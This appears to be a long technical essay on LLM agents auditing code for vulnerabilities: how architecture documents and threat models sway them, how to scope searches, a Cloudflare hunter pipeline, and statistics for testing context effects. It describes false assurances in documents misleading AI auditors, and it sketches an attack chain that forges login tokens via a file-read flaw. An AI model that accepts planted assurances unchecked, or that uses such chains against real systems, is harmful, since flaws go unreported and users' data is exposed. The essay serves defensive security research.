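An automatic reminder could catch some of these cases. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a program that warns an agent when code has changed but the document about it has not. In that project, outdated documents had at least twice caused agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Such a program can detect that the gateway's code has changed, but not whether the sentence about ownership is still true. If the sentence was false from the start, there may be no change to trigger a warning.

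### Documents written by a model

A team can avoid stale documents by having a model write new ones from the current code, but these have errors of their own. For Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *The Code of Theseus*, three open-weight models wrote requirements and architecture documents for 1,000 repositories, and another model rated them from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the best and worst of the three:

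| Quality | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Free of contradictions | 4.31 | 3.60 |
| Clear | 4.14 | 3.92 |
| Correct | 3.02 | 2.11 |
| Relationships between the parts | 2.65 | 2.05 |
| Requirements such as security and performance | 2.52 | 1.77 |

The documents read well but were less accurate, and were especially weak on how parts connect, which an auditor needs to know to find trust boundaries. The scores are only a rough guide because no human checked them, and because the models that wrote the documents saw a dependency map and some project files instead of the full source code. A stronger model with the full source code might do much better.

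Developers gave a more favourable verdict in *CIAO* (De Luca, Santilli and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 wrote architecture documents for 22 repositories from their source code, and a developer of each repository judged the result. Nineteen agreed that the components section was accurate, and 19 said the same of the section on concerns such as security and logging. The system overview and the section on outside users and systems drew more disagreement. In their written comments, the developers mentioned problems with the deployment description 14 times.

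An auditor uses the deployment description to determine which parts of a system the internet can reach, so an error there could make a public service look internal. The developers gave their impressions without checking every statement, so they may have missed errors. Each document cost $1.19 on average and took about three minutes to generate, which makes it tempting to skip reviewing it.

Threat models written by AI can also look better than they are. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* criticises a threat model for a small web application, which it attributes to Claude. The threat model's list of assets should name things worth protecting, but it includes the integrity of the server "through unsafe object deserialization", which is a method of attack. The post calls the result "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert", and argues that nobody can tell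 what a better threat model would have found. The post examines only one answer to a short, general prompt, and the blog's publisher sells threat modelling training. But the criticism of the list is easy to verify, and an auditor given this threat model would be unlikely to look for other ways to compromise the server.

### One document, many agents

MacDonald and colleagues' pipeline gives the auditing agents and the sceptical reviewer the same architecture summary and threat model. Anthropic likewise recommends using one threat model both to direct the search and to filter the findings. A second agent can catch the first one's reasoning errors, but if both have read that the gateway checks ownership, both may dismiss flaw C.

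Repeating the audit doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose an auditor without the false sentence has a 50 percent chance of finding flaw C in each run. Five independent runs will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But if the sentence misleads the auditor in every run, five runs are no better than one, and their agreement makes the wrong verdict look more certain. If a user trusts that verdict and lowers C's rating in Codex Security, the refined threat model could carry the error into later scans.

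A correction to a shared document also reaches every agent that reads it, so it makes sense to check the document before the audit. Anthropic suggests having the model interview someone who knows the system, which can reveal facts that are not in the code. Liu and Gao recommend verifying guarantees before the auditor sees them. For the invoice service, an agent could look for the code or setting that implements each protection in the architecture document, record its location, and mark any protection it cannot find as unconfirmed. Reading the gateway's code once would be enough to expose the false sentence.

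## Does a narrow scope help or harm the search?

A team with accurate documents still has to decide how much of the system each agent should examine. In May 2026, two companies published advice that at first seems to conflict. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own repositories. When given the instruction "Find vulnerabilities in this repository", the model searched without focus. It did better when Cloudflare asked for one class of flaw in one named function and supplied the trust boundary above it, an architecture document and a record of earlier coverage. Nine days later, Anthropic warned in its guide that more prescriptive instructions make the search worse, because models with long checklists find fewer novel bugs.

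The two pieces of advice are compatible if one separates three decisions:

- how much code one agent reads
- how the instructions tell it to search
- what the audit may report

Cloudflare mainly advises limiting how much code each agent reads, while Anthropic warns against dictating the method. Anthropic also recommends dividing the code among parallel agents and does not object to asking for a specific class of flaw.

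Neither Cloudflare nor Anthropic published a controlled comparison. Cloudflare sells services that block attacks before they reach an application, and its post recommends such defences. But it has less to gain from its advice on searching than Anthropic, which sells both the models and an auditor.

### How much code one agent reads

Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session usefully covers about 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. After that, the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, fills up. The software then compresses the earlier text, and findings can get lost.

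The *Antaeus* experiment supports small tasks, but only if the agent also learns about the rest of the system. Armillotta and colleagues compared four ways of using Opus 4.7 on the same 35 repositories:

| How the model searched | Known flaws found, of 35 | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Explored the repository freely | 5 | 410 |
| Explored it with a list of functions to prioritise | 13 | 1,060 |
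| Examined each listed function alone | 9 | 2,009 |
| Examined each listed function with neighbouring code and a repository summary | 20 | 1,732 |

Agents that explored freely stopped early and examined only some of the functions, even when they had the list. Their reports were no less accurate, since the first and last methods both found about one known flaw for every 85 other findings. The last method found four times as many known flaws as the first because it covered all the listed code and had the context to judge it. Agents given functions without context did worse than agents that explored freely with the list.

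More surrounding code does not always help, though. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports 12 comparisons between different amounts of code from other functions. Only three showed a significant difference, and in all three, less code gave better results. Armillotta and colleagues included only functions that the examined function calls directly, partly to avoid diluting the model's attention.

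### What a hint gives away

Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, tested how much models depend on someone telling them where to look. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers two flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. One is in OpenBSD's handling of network connections, and the other lets an attacker run code through FreeBSD's network file system. Five models each made eight attempts with the whole source file and eight with only the flawed function. This table counts the attempts whose main finding was at least partly the real flaw:

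| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

DeepSeek's last result is a range because Semgrep reports no successes in its summary but up to three in its detailed results. The table leaves out DeepSeek's first attempt on the OpenBSD function, when it named every part of the flaw but concluded that the code was safe.

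Some attempts with the whole file failed even though the model mentioned the right function. Qwen mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight attempts, but seven times its main finding was a different bug. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven attempts, but each time it reported something else first.

An even more revealing hint describes how the flaw works. Semgrep argues that AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability discovery, gave its models this kind of hint, but AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the test as isolating the relevant code and passing it to small, cheap models. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

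Such a result does not measure discovery, because whoever wrote the hint had already found the flaw. It also reveals little about false alarms unless the test includes sound code. According to a reader's comment on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, AISLE's models flagged the flawed function in 18 of 18 tests, but also the repaired version in 12 of 18. At those rates, an auditor that checked 3,000 functions, one of them flawed, would flag that one and about 2,000 sound ones. The real number would probably be lower, because a repaired function resembles a flawed one more than most sound code does.

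The same problem affects Semgrep's recommendation that conventional software first pick out suspicious code for a model to examine, a result the company admits it welcomes. In the experiment, people who knew the answer picked the function. The results therefore show what models can do after a perfect filter, but not how often a real filter would select the right code. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that the company connected Semgrep's scanner to its auditor, but the agents searching for flaws never used it in a month.

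AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, is better evidence of discovery. A simple system scanned whole codebases with no hints about where to look, and maintainers confirmed new bugs it found in FreeBSD.

How much a hint helps depends on which part of the task is difficult. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests how well AI agents attack simulated systems. For web applications, giving agents the vulnerable addresses raised the success rate by 12.1 percentage points on average, and further hints added only 3.3 points. In tasks that begin after an initial break-in, a map of the network added nothing, while hints about the specific flaws added 13.4 points.

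### Instructions that dictate the method

Anthropic advises teams to explain why they are scanning, what the system is and which findings matter, but to let the model choose its method. Hints based on evidence can still help. One team condensed hundreds of past security fixes into short descriptions of typical bugs. It then asked the model whether each fix was complete and whether developers had applied it everywhere else. The team found three exploitable flaws in an hour.

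Two experiments with much longer instructions found more flaws overall. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a few sentences asking for vulnerabilities with a long prompt that contained a table of about 27 kinds of flaw, a severity guide and advice on avoiding false positives. The average number of confirmed flaws rose for all four models:

| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
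| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 |

This contradicts Anthropic less than it might seem. The long prompt included an instruction to look for every kind of flaw, including those not in the table, so the table suggested ideas without limiting the search to them. GPT-5.5, which the researchers classed as the strongest model, had the smallest relative gain. GLM-5.1 cost about five times as much per run with the long prompt, so part of its gain probably came from doing more work.

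*Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studied even longer instructions. Agents wrote a "playbook" on how to audit software, revising it after each batch of audits with known answers. GPT-5.4's playbook reached 1,616 lines and GLM-5.1's reached 2,177. The researchers then tested both models on 371 vulnerabilities published later. The playbook raised the number of target flaws found from 6 to 23 for GPT-5.4 and from 36 to 42 for GLM-5.1.

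In roughly 2 to 7 percent of cases, however, only the auditor with an empty playbook found the target. Wang and colleagues think the playbook focused the auditor on certain components, so it missed simpler bugs that a freer search would have found. If the percentages refer to all 371 cases, the 7 percent must be GLM-5.1's result, because no other model in the comparison found that many flaws with an empty playbook. GLM-5.1 would then have lost about 26 of its original 36 flaws and gained about 32 others. Some of that turnover would happen anyway, since two runs of the same auditor seldom find exactly the same flaws.

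GPT-5.4's playbook limited the auditor to three to six groups of components at a time, while GLM-5.1's repeated the instruction to continue through every class of flaw. A small Qwen model found 4 target flaws with an empty playbook, 7 with GPT-5.4's and 17 with GLM-5.1's. Weaker models may need the explicit steps that Anthropic considers unnecessary for the strongest ones.

These experiments do not settle whether checklists reduce novel discoveries. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for the target flaw, so finding a different real flaw counted as a miss. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted all confirmed flaws, but did not measure how unusual they were.

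### Different instructions, different flaws

In experiments at Security Research Labs (SRLabs), Karsten Nohl used one model to plan a code review and another to read the code. SRLabs sells code reviews and belongs to the security group Allurity. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl had Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each write instructions for a small Qwen model running on a laptop. The planning models saw file names, database structure and web routes, but no source code. The Qwen model then used each set of instructions to review a financial application and a voting application.

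With Fable 5's targeted instructions, the Qwen model found all the known, difficult bugs that Nohl used as a check and made one false report. With Opus 4.8's broader instructions, it missed some of those bugs but produced more findings, including two it rated Critical that it never reported with Fable 5's instructions. One of the two was a way to stuff the ballot box without logging in.

A combined list can never be shorter than either of its parts, so a fairer comparison, which Nohl doesn't report, would use two runs with the same planner's instructions. Galea Curmi and Wilde provide stronger evidence for combining models. They confirmed 265 flaws across 24 combinations of model and software. The best combination found 160 of these in two runs, and 38 came from one model only. They also found that context changed which kinds of flaws models reported without increasing the total. Models given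 a map of function calls reported fewer secrets in log files and more server-side request forgery.

SRLabs also found that splitting one large review into several smaller ones raised the number of findings from 22 to 43 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 28 to 54 for GLM-5. These are raw counts, so some findings may be false, and five of GLM-5's 54 were duplicates. The split also caused the Qwen model to miss that the financial application logged bank identifiers, since the relevant file and the check for logging were in different tasks.

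### From one document to fifty hunters

Cloudflare's pipeline divides the work into small tasks and has separate steps to correct the errors this causes. Agents first read the repository and write an architecture document covering build commands, trust boundaries, entry points and likely targets. They also write the first tasks and can add classes of flaw specific to that repository.

About fifty agents, which Cloudflare calls hunters, then work in parallel. Each one looks for one class of flaw in a limited area, and can compile and run code to test an attack. Cloudflare keeps each agent below 25 percent of its context window. Cloudflare tunes the hunters to report too much, so an independent agent that cannot report flaws of its own tries to disprove each finding.

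| Step | What it does | Error it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture document | Gives every hunter the same description of the system | A hunter with a small task does not know what surrounds it |
| New hunter | Takes over a suspicious path that lies outside another hunter's task | The original hunter ignores the path, or follows it and neglects its own task |
| Gap filling | Sends thinly covered areas back to the queue | Hunters drift towards classes of flaw they have already found |
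| Repeat of empty hunts | Reruns any hunt that produced no findings | A crashed or superficial hunt looks like evidence of sound code |
| Merging | Combines findings with the same root cause | Several hunters report one flaw separately |
| Tracing | Checks whether attackers can reach a flaw in shared code through each program that uses it | A hunter confined to one repository cannot see who supplies the input |

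The gap-filling step uses a grid of areas and classes of flaw. For the invoice service, one cell would be "customer interface, missing permission checks", where flaw C belongs. If the hunters found flaw A early and kept looking for more injections, that cell would get little coverage, and the pipeline would create a new task for it. Cloudflare repeats this until new tasks stop producing findings. Each extra pass costs about half as much as the first hunt.

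Tracing starts after the pipeline confirms a flaw in a shared library. A separate agent searches each repository that uses the library for a path from outside input to the flaw. If it finds one, the pipeline creates new hunting tasks in that repository. Cloudflare considers this the most important step because it shows whether an attacker can reach the flaw.

By June 2026, the hunters had produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 passed validation. The share rejected at validation had fallen from 40 to 11 percent, which Cloudflare attributes to better context from the first step. The company changed the pipeline constantly, so other improvements may have contributed. A more lenient validator would also lower the rejection rate. Cloudflare does not claim to know how many flaws the pipeline misses. A single run of an earlier, simpler version found about half the bugs that repeated runs found.

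The grid can reveal neglected cells only for the areas it lists. If the team removes the import job from the list, no empty cell will draw attention to flaw D.

### Searching the import job or leaving it out

A scope definition can limit the search or only the report. For flaw D, where a supplier's upload can make the import job open any file on the server, the choice has these consequences:

| How the team applies the scope | What happens to D | What the team can do later |
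|---|---|---|
| Leaves the import job out of the search | No agent examines the code | Nothing in the results points to D |
| Lets agents read the job but not report flaws in it | An agent may notice D, but produces no finding | The results still contain no record of D |
| Searches the job and labels findings there "out of scope" | D appears in the results with its label | Send D to the job's owners or widen the scope |

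The middle option resembles the "context only" setting in Claude Security. It can help the auditor understand the included components, but it still removes D from the results.

Filtering after the search also makes it possible to recover real flaws that the filter wrongly rejects. Anthropic found that agents told to search and verify at the same time dropped real flaws that a separate verifier would have confirmed. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own findings in a separate session and saved the ones it rejected. Reviewers later judged 680 of 1,232 rejected reports to be correct. Many duplicated findings the model had accepted, but deleting the rejected reports would have removed 455 confirmed findings from their runs.

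Excluding the import job is especially risky because an attacker can use it to reach components that are in scope. Suppose that the gateway's secret key for signing login tokens is stored on the same server, and that the import job quotes unreadable lines in the error message it sends to the supplier. An attack could then work like this:

1. A supplier uploads an invoice file that names the key file as an attachment.
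2. The import job opens the key file, cannot read it as an invoice, and quotes the key in its error message.
3. The supplier uses the key to create a login token for any customer.
4. The gateway accepts the token, and the customer interface returns that customer's invoices.

The attack works even if the gateway and the customer interface have no flaws. An auditor limited to those components could correctly conclude that nobody can forge a token without the key, but miss that a supplier can obtain the key. Someone other than the customer can then read the customer's invoices, which is the harm the threat model is meant to prevent.

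A filter that removes every finding in the import job would hide this chain even after a full search. The filter should therefore consider what the attacker can reach as well as where the flaw is. A useful label might read:

> A flaw in the import job lets a supplier read any file on the server. The job is out of scope, but the flaw exposes the login gateway's signing key, which is in scope.

Searching everything costs more, and Anthropic notes that some codebases are too large to scan completely. A team may also lack permission to test a component that another company runs. In those cases, the audit can still cover the excluded component's connections to the rest of the system. For the import job, it would be enough to record that suppliers choose the file names and that the job's account can read the signing key. Those two facts give the team a reason to look at the job before relying on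 the key being secret, though they do not prove that D exists.

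## How can the effect of context be separated from chance?

Suppose the invoice company audits its service, then adds an architecture document to the auditor's context and audits it again. The second audit reports some new flaws and omits some that the first reported. The document may be the reason, but two audits with the same context would also have differed.

### Identical scans, different findings

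In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for images. The same model scanned the code ten times, judging the same 8,115 places under the same instructions. The number of findings was fairly steady, at 125 to 147 per scan, but the findings themselves varied. Of the 243 different findings across the ten scans, 56 appeared every time and 55 only once. On average, a second scan added 32 findings that the first had missed. A team that had given the model a new document between the two scans could easily have attributed all 32 to the document.

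Snyk (2026) ran 300 scans of ten small JavaScript projects, 250 of them with Claude models and the rest with its own conventional scanner. Each setup scanned each project five times. The models reported 161 findings outside Snyk's reference set, and 80 of these appeared in only one of five identical runs. Of the 158 findings that matched the reference set, 134 appeared in all five runs.

Snyk sells the scanner and used its output as the reference set, so a match shows agreement with the scanner, not necessarily a real flaw. The way Snyk counted may also exaggerate the contrast between matched and unmatched findings. A finding matched if it named the right type of flaw, even in the wrong file, but two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they also agreed on the file and line. The variation also depended on the model, so a team has to measure it for its own auditor. Of Claude Sonnet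 4.6's 60 unmatched findings at its medium setting, 37 appeared only once, while none of Claude Opus 4.6's five did.

Agents vary because they make many choices during an audit, such as which file to open next. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an upper limit for the chance that two runs make all the same choices:

> Chance of identical runs ≤ κ^L

The chance that two runs make all the same choices is at most κ^L, where L is the number of choices and κ is the highest chance that any one of them comes out the same way again. With 200 choices and a κ of 99 percent, that limit is about 13 percent, although two runs can still reach the same findings by different routes. Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, makes runs a little more repeatable. But models do not always repeat their answers even at a temperature of zero, as Liu and Gao point out.

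### Five versions of the context

To isolate the effect of context, an experiment can give the same auditor the same code with different text. For flaw C, the missing ownership check in the customer interface, the texts might be:

| Condition | Text for the auditor |
|---|---|
| No context | None |
| Accurate | Customers may see only their own invoices. The gateway checks only the login. The customer interface looks up each invoice by its number. |
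| Accurate but irrelevant | Suppliers may upload invoices only as PDFs. The gateway compresses all large responses. The import job starts every night at half past two. |
| False assurance | The accurate text, but ending "The customer interface checks who owns each invoice it returns." |
| False alarm | The accurate text, but ending "The customer interface never checks who owns an invoice it returns." |

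The difference in verdicts between no context and the accurate text is the whole effect of adding a document, including any effect of having more to read. The irrelevant text has the same number of words, so adding it measures the effect of the extra reading. If the irrelevant text changes the verdicts as much as the accurate text does, the facts about ownership made no difference.

In *Trusting the Tool*, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose by 6 points with true notes about operations near the fix and did not change with true notes about other operations. The 6-point gain could be due to chance (95% CI −1 to +12), but there was no sign that adding notes helped regardless of their content. Galea Curmi and Wilde did not include a control text as long as their documentation excerpts, so they could not separate the effect of the excerpts' content from the effect of the added length.

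The accurate text must not give away the answer. If it stated that the customer interface lacks an ownership check, the experiment would mainly test whether the auditor can repeat what it read.

The false assurance and the false alarm each replace one sentence of the accurate text, so both should be compared with that text. Comparing them with the no-context condition would mix the harm from the false sentence with the benefit of the true ones. The experiment needs both false statements because an auditor may check alarms but accept assurances, as most of Liu and Gao's models did.

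### Flawed code and its repair

Each case should include the flawed code and the same code after its repair. In the runs without notes in *Trusting the Tool*, deepseek-chat detected 45 percent of the flawed functions and cleared about 73 percent of the repaired ones, while deepseek-flash, which reasoned first, detected 78 percent and cleared only 36 percent. Their ability to tell flawed code from repaired code, measured by d', was about the same. If a document had the same effect as switching from deepseek-chat to deepseek-flash, a test without repaired code would make it appear to greatly improve the auditor.

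Repaired code is also a better comparison than unrelated sound code because it has nearly the same length, style and purpose as the flawed version. The same sentence can also be false for one version and true for the other. For example, "The customer interface checks who owns each invoice it returns" is false for the flawed version of the invoice service and true for the repaired one. An auditor that checks the sentence against the code will flag the flawed version and clear the repaired one, while an auditor that simply believes the sentence will clear both.

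The repaired version may contain another flaw, so graders should check which flaw a report describes before they call the report a false alarm. They should not know which text the auditor read, since that could influence their judgement.

### Changing one thing at a time

Everything except the context has to stay the same: the model version, its reasoning effort, its tools, the instructions and the output format. Galea Curmi and Wilde's main comparison shows why. It compares a short prompt with a long prompt plus a map of how functions call one another, so it changes the instructions and the context together. These are the confirmed flaws in each of the two runs:

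| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Long prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88, 72 | 91, 82 | 78, 82 |
| Composer-2.5 | 74, 71 | 93, 90 | 90, 84 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36, 25 | 81, 62 | 29, 55 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16, 10 | 19, 23 | 26, 25 |

GLM-5.1 found 38 percent more flaws with the long prompt and the map than with the short prompt, but it found far more still with the long prompt alone. The 38 percent gain therefore does not show a benefit of context. The researchers acknowledge that only Gemma-4-31B gained from adding the map to the long prompt.

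The table also shows that two runs can establish little. GPT-5.5's count with the long prompt and map was 10 lower than with the short prompt in the first run and 10 higher in the second. The average difference is zero, but that is poor evidence of no effect. For GLM-5.1, the count was 7 lower in the first run and 30 higher in the second.

Settings can also change by accident. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 35 flaws in one run and 64 in the other. Chance could explain some of that gap, but the two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort.

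*Chasing Shadows*, which Evertz, Risse and colleagues presented at the 2026 NDSS security conference, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and found that 53 described their model too vaguely to identify the exact version. To show why the version matters, the researchers tested three versions of GPT-4 on recognising hateful posts. The versions detected 82, 41 and 62 percent of those posts. The two with lower detection rates also had higher precision, so they may simply have applied a stricter threshold for flagging a post. An update to an auditor's model could similarly change how many vulnerabilities it detects in code.

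A provider may also update a model without changing its name. If no dated version is available, the team should run all five conditions over the same days in mixed order, so that an update affects them about equally. If the team runs every audit without context in May and every audit with context in June, it cannot tell whether a difference in results came from the document or from an update.

### Counting the cases that changed

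Suppose that an auditor examines 100 flawed cases, once without the document and once with it:

| | Found with the document | Missed with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the document | 60 | 15 |
| Missed without the document | 4 | 21 |

The detection rate falls from 75 to 64 percent. To judge whether chance could explain this, the exact McNemar test uses only the 19 cases whose result changed. If the document had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 19 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 4:

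> p = 2 × [C(19,0) + C(19,1) + C(19,2) + C(19,3) + C(19,4)] / 2^19
>
> p = 2 × 5,036 / 524,288 ≈ 0.02

C(19,4) is the number of ways to choose 4 of the 19 cases, and the factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. So if the document made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. This does not mean there is a 98 percent chance that the document did harm.

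Pairing matters because some flaws are much harder to find than others, and both audits cover the same flaws. A standard test that treated the two audits as separate groups of 100 cases would give a p-value of about 0.09. The team should also report the effect size, which here is a drop of 11 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 19 points, so the harm could be minor or serious.

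When only a few cases change, the result can be due to chance even if every change goes in the same direction. With false assurances, deepseek-v4-pro missed four flaws it had found with true notes, and it found none that it had missed with true notes. A four-to-zero split has a p-value of 0.125. The smallest split with a p-value below 0.05 is six to zero.

The auditor's flag rate on the repaired versions helps show whether the document made it worse at telling flawed versions from repaired ones or only less willing to flag. If it flagged 30 percent of the repaired versions without the document and 19 percent with it, d' would stay at about 1.2, so only its willingness to flag would have changed.

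The paired counts also cast doubt on Shahriar and colleagues' view that changing the code's stated author had two real effects on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that cancelled each other out. The model changed 12 verdicts in one direction and 15 in the other, but identical runs also produce changes in both directions, and this split is nearly even. Repeating both conditions on these 27 functions would show which changes recur.

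### Repeated runs and many comparisons

Repeated runs of one case are not independent, so a team cannot enter them into the McNemar test as new cases. Suppose that when a document is added, the auditor misses 8 flaws it had found before and finds 4 it had missed, which gives a p of 0.39. If the team runs every case five times and gets the same verdicts each time, it might count 40 losses and 20 gains, for a p of about 0.01, even though it has not tested any additional flaws.

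A better method is to calculate, for each case, the share of runs that found the flaw with the document and subtract the share that found it without. If four of five runs find flaw C without the document and one of five finds it with the document, the difference is −60 percentage points. The average of these differences over all cases is the effect of the document.

The team then uses a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain that average is. It draws 100 cases at random from its 100, with repeats allowed, and keeps all runs of a case together. It recalculates the average and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of these averages form a confidence interval.

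Cases can also depend on one another. In the Pillow scans, the model judged the code in small batches, and verdicts that changed between runs tended to change together within a batch (a correlation of 0.71) but not across batches. Flaws from the same project may also behave similarly. When cases are related in these ways, the bootstrap should draw whole batches or projects instead of single flaws.

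One check is to run the same condition twice. Because the context is identical, any difference between the two sets of runs is due to chance, and the document's effect should be clearly larger than that difference. More runs make each case's detection rate more precise, but testing whether the effect extends to other flaws requires more cases.

Testing more documents or models also increases the chance of a false positive. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons and no document has any effect, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one p value will be below 0.05. The Holm correction reduces this risk by comparing the lowest p value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next lowest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p value is not below its threshold. In a set of four comparisons, the lowest p value would have to be below 0.0125, so the earlier result of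 0.02 would not pass if it were the lowest.

Shahriar and colleagues tested 144 gaps in detection rates and found 133 significant at the 0.05 level. They do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven significant gaps, so their overall result is secure, but the weakest individual gaps are less certain.

Correcting p-values does not prevent a team from overestimating the option it picked as the best. Liu and Gao's rewording of assurances had a corrected p of 0.001 on the original functions but failed on new ones. It is safer to choose the document on one set of cases, write down the main comparison, and test it once on another set. Liu and Gao recorded digital fingerprints of their plan and analysis program before one of their tests but published them only afterwards, so outsiders cannot confirm the date. A public timestamp would have let them do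 so.

### Problems that more runs cannot fix

A model's training data may already include the test flaws. Evertz and colleagues found that this certainly or probably affected 47 of the 72 papers. When they trained a small model on a fifth of the test cases, its F1 score, which combines detection and precision, rose by between 0.08 and 0.11.

They also looked for signs that larger models had memorised PrimeVul, the collection of flaws that Shahriar and colleagues and Liu and Gao used. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 developers' notes on code changes, and no model could complete any of them. This is some evidence against memorisation, but newer models may differ, and a model might remember that a function was flawed without being able to reproduce its code.

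Memorised flaws can hide a difference between conditions. If the model has memorised flaw C, it may report it whatever the document contains. Memorisation alone does not create a difference, because the same code appears in every condition. But a document that names the project could trigger recall, so the name should appear in every condition or in none. Using flaws that became public after the model's training ended, or never became public, avoids most of this problem.

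Repeating a scan cannot show whether a finding is real, because the runs can all agree on a real flaw or a false one. In one of Snyk's projects, all 25 model runs reported a database injection that was missing from the reference set, and Snyk concluded that the flaw was probably real. In another, all 25 reported an injection in a function that prints the query but never contacts a database. If a document helps an auditor find real flaws that are missing from the reference set, the score will wrongly count them as false alarms. Someone therefore has to check the unmatched findings by hand.

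If an auditor flags nearly everything, as kimi-k2.6 did, a small effect would not show that it ignores alarms. The team can run a pilot without context and select cases that the auditor sometimes finds and sometimes misses.

The condition without context needs its own run, separate from the pilot. If a team uses the pilot to select flaws that the auditor happened to miss once, the auditor will find some of them on the next attempt, whatever text it is given. Liu and Gao abandoned an analysis for this reason, after prompt changes that added no information altered about as many verdicts as the notes had.

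Results may also fail to carry over to other auditors or tasks. In 34 of the 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, the researchers certainly or probably extended their conclusions to models they had not tested. Similarly, experiments on single functions may not predict results on a whole system, because they cannot show whether an auditor with search tools would look up the code behind an assurance.

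In a whole system, the auditor may also miss a flaw before any model judges it. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public, but only five reached the model in Wu and colleagues' scans. Earlier steps had either not selected the other 16 or filtered them out, so a document given only to the model could not have helped find them. A whole-system test should therefore record which code the auditor examined as well as what it reported.

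A test on ten known flaws in one repository also has fewer than ten independent cases, because the flaws share the same architecture document. One false sentence about the gateway could affect whether the auditor finds several of them. To find out whether a kind of document helps in general, researchers need many repositories. A team with only one can still learn how its own auditor responds to its own documents.

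## How does a team calibrate an auditor on its own system?

To calibrate an auditor, a team runs it on cases whose correct answers are already known and changes its documents or settings where it goes wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a reference set from past incidents, rejected reports and seeded flaws.
2. Have people who know the system agree on the severity of each flaw before they see the auditor's ratings.
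3. Run a blind pass, without the system context, and an informed pass, with it.
4. Examine every finding that appears, vanishes or changes level between the two passes.
5. Repeat the calibration when the documents, the system or the model change.

### Building the reference set

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) describe a reference set they built at Airbnb from vulnerabilities reported by outside researchers, penetration testers and Airbnb's own engineers. They kept the vulnerabilities that were linked to the code change that fixed them, and used the code just before each fix as the flawed case and the code just after it as the repaired case. A language model then checked that it could detect the reported flaw in the first version but not in the second. After they dropped the unclear cases, 49 flaws remained.

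In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check on 265 flaws from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Where possible, they confirmed that the same attack failed on the code from before the flaw existed, worked on the flawed code, and failed again after the repair. Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48.

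Past incidents include only the kinds of flaw that someone has already found. At Airbnb, faulty permission checks were heavily over-represented, so Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri sampled them separately from the other flaws. A team can also seed flaws of the missing kinds. In *CyberForge* (2026), a model seeds a flaw by making one small change that weakens an existing security check. For example, the invoice company could remove the ownership check from the function that exports invoices as PDFs. Seeded flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the team should report results for the two separately.

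Rejected reports show whether the auditor repeats findings that the owners don't want. They are not rare. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) counts 1,400 unaccepted reports among 9,942 published on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. The team should write down why it rejected each report, for example "administrators may run any command" for flaw B, and check that the reason still holds. If the team rejected a report of a real flaw by mistake, the calibration will favour auditors that miss that flaw.

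The auditor must not be able to look up the answers. Yang and colleagues removed the version history and switched off web access. The documents can also reveal answers. Anthropic recommends building threat models partly from past vulnerabilities, so a threat model may describe the incident behind a test case. For the calibration, the team can delete such mentions or use flaws discovered after the document was written. The architecture document should also describe the same version of the system as the test case.

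Testing an auditor on a few dozen known flaws gives only a rough estimate of the share it finds. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the code changes that had introduced 40 of Airbnb's flaws, it found 52.5 percent of the flaws, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 37.5 to 67.1 percent.

### Agreeing on severity

At least two people who know the system should rate each flaw separately and then discuss their differences. They need to do this before seeing the auditor's ratings, which could anchor their own. They also have to decide whether they are rating the product or the company's installation, since the same flaw can have a different CVSS score in each. If they cannot agree because the policy is unclear, the threat model is incomplete, and the case should stay out of the rating measures until the owners have clarified it.

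To compare ratings, the team can number the levels from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical and use three measures:

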